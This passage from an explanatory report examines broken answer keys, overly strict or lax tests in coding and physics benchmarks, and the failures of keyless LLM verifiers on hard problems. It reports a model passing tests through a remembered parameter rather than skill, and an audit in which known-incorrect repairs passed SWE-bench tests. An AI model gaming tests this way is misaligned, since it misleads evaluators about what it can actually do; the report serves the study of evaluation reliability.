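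The audit found 82 faulty problems, which is 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. That is a minimum, since the tests for the 362 problems outside the audit may also reject some working repairs. The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, because OpenAI selected ones that o3 had often failed, and tests that reject working code make failure more likely.

Benchmark designers create the same selection effect when they keep only questions that current models fail. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and a model answers 80% of all questions correctly. It fails 190 of the 950 questions with correct keys and is marked wrong on the other 50, so 21% of the questions kept have wrong keys. If the model answers 95% correctly, the share rises to about 51%. Chandra and colleagues avoided this by keeping problems that AI agents could solve.

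Overly strict tests can also reward memory instead of skill. GPT-5.2 passed the tests for 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Unlike the 59.4% figure, this estimate refers to the whole set, because a program screened all the tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. Engineers judged 249 of them broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Tests can also accept broken code. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which, for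 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified problems, an attacker found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests.

### Why judging without a key fails on hard problems

Asking a language model to judge each answer without a key does not solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that one such verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

The figures come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 15 language models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, 64 times each, and measured difficulty by how often the models succeeded. GPT-4o then judged answers without seeing the key. For the comparison, the researchers sampled 5,000 correct answers from each quarter of the problems.

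The cause seems to be that the verifier often solves the problem itself and checks the answer against its own solution, which is most often wrong on hard problems. When another model examined GPT-4o's reasoning, it found such errors in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. They are a major cause, but more than half of those rejections remain unexplained.

On some hard multiple-choice questions, verifiers accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones, so J was negative. A verifier that always gets a question wrong will reject every correct answer and accept a wrong answer that matches its own.

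GPT-4o is far behind current models, which would solve many of these problems. But Zhou and colleagues also tested two models that reason at length before judging, and they also rejected more correct answers on harder problems. A stronger verifier would probably do the same on problems that were hard enough for it, and those problems best separate leading models.

Errors by strong models are also harder to detect. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Even if it accepted every correct answer from the strong model, its J would be only 0.17.

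### Ways of settling a disputed answer

Expert appeals, as in *TheoPhysEval*, can correct both the key and the question. However, nobody appeals against an accepted answer, so a wrong answer that matches a wrong key stays marked correct, and appeals can only raise the model's score. An audit can avoid this by mixing accepted and rejected answers and hiding the original verdicts from reviewers. Kamalloo and colleagues had reviewers work this way, but used the judgments only to add answers to the key.

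Experts also disagree about what is at fault when an answer is rejected. Two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 rejected answers in the physics audit and assigned the fault differently in 56 cases (28.6%), which a third review settled. Most of these disagreements were only about whether to blame the grader or the benchmark, but 22 were about whether the model was wrong. Even if all 22 had been decided against GPT-5.6-Sol, it would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 cases. A bigger concern is that every reviewer saw a preliminary assessment written by an AI system, which could have influenced them all in the same direction.

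CritPt is a set of research-level physics problems whose official answer key is not public. Ansari and colleagues had specialists derive their own answers to 56 of the 70 problems, with AI assistance allowed. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against this new key before anyone had repaired the questions, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. If the specialists relied on AI tools, some of their answers may contain the same mistakes as the model's. But Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 of the problem statements, and its own model then scored 88.4%, so shared mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

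An easier way to find suspicious keys is to look for questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Someone should then check the key, since models make similar mistakes and their agreement doesn't prove it wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, were together worth only about two independent votes.

Using a vote among model answers to correct an answer key can introduce errors. One HLE-Physics question asks for the sum of three numbers. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the numbers to be 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals in all four attempts. A vote among those attempts would have replaced the correct answer, 192, with a wrong one. Voting can also reject a correct answer that only the best model finds. In *TheoPhysEval*, GPT-6 Astra solved three problems that the next-best agent got wrong.

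In mathematics, a formal proof can settle whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. The proof checker Lean verifies every step, but someone must first translate the question into Lean's formal language, and Lean cannot check whether the translation matches the original. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings. Some formal statements had no content, and others could not be proved. Formal proof is also little help with questions of fact, such as which disease a patient has.

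Question writers can prevent some disputes by ensuring that only one answer fits. Chandra and colleagues asked for numbers instead of formulas, which can take many equivalent forms. For example, one physicist had originally asked for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light in a solid. The final version gives the material's properties, the particles' speed and two possible masses, and asks for two numbers in specified units, so a program can compare the answers without a language model judge.

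Ansari and colleagues made a similar repair to a CritPt question about the energy of a magnetic system. The original question did not specify which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. They added the full equation, which left only one correct answer.

Even with this precision, the key can be wrong, since the physicists' errors in *TheoPhysEval* were in solutions to questions of this kind. Ambiguities can also remain, as in the two problems with open conventions. Requiring this precision also excludes questions that have many right answers, such as the one about government monopolies.
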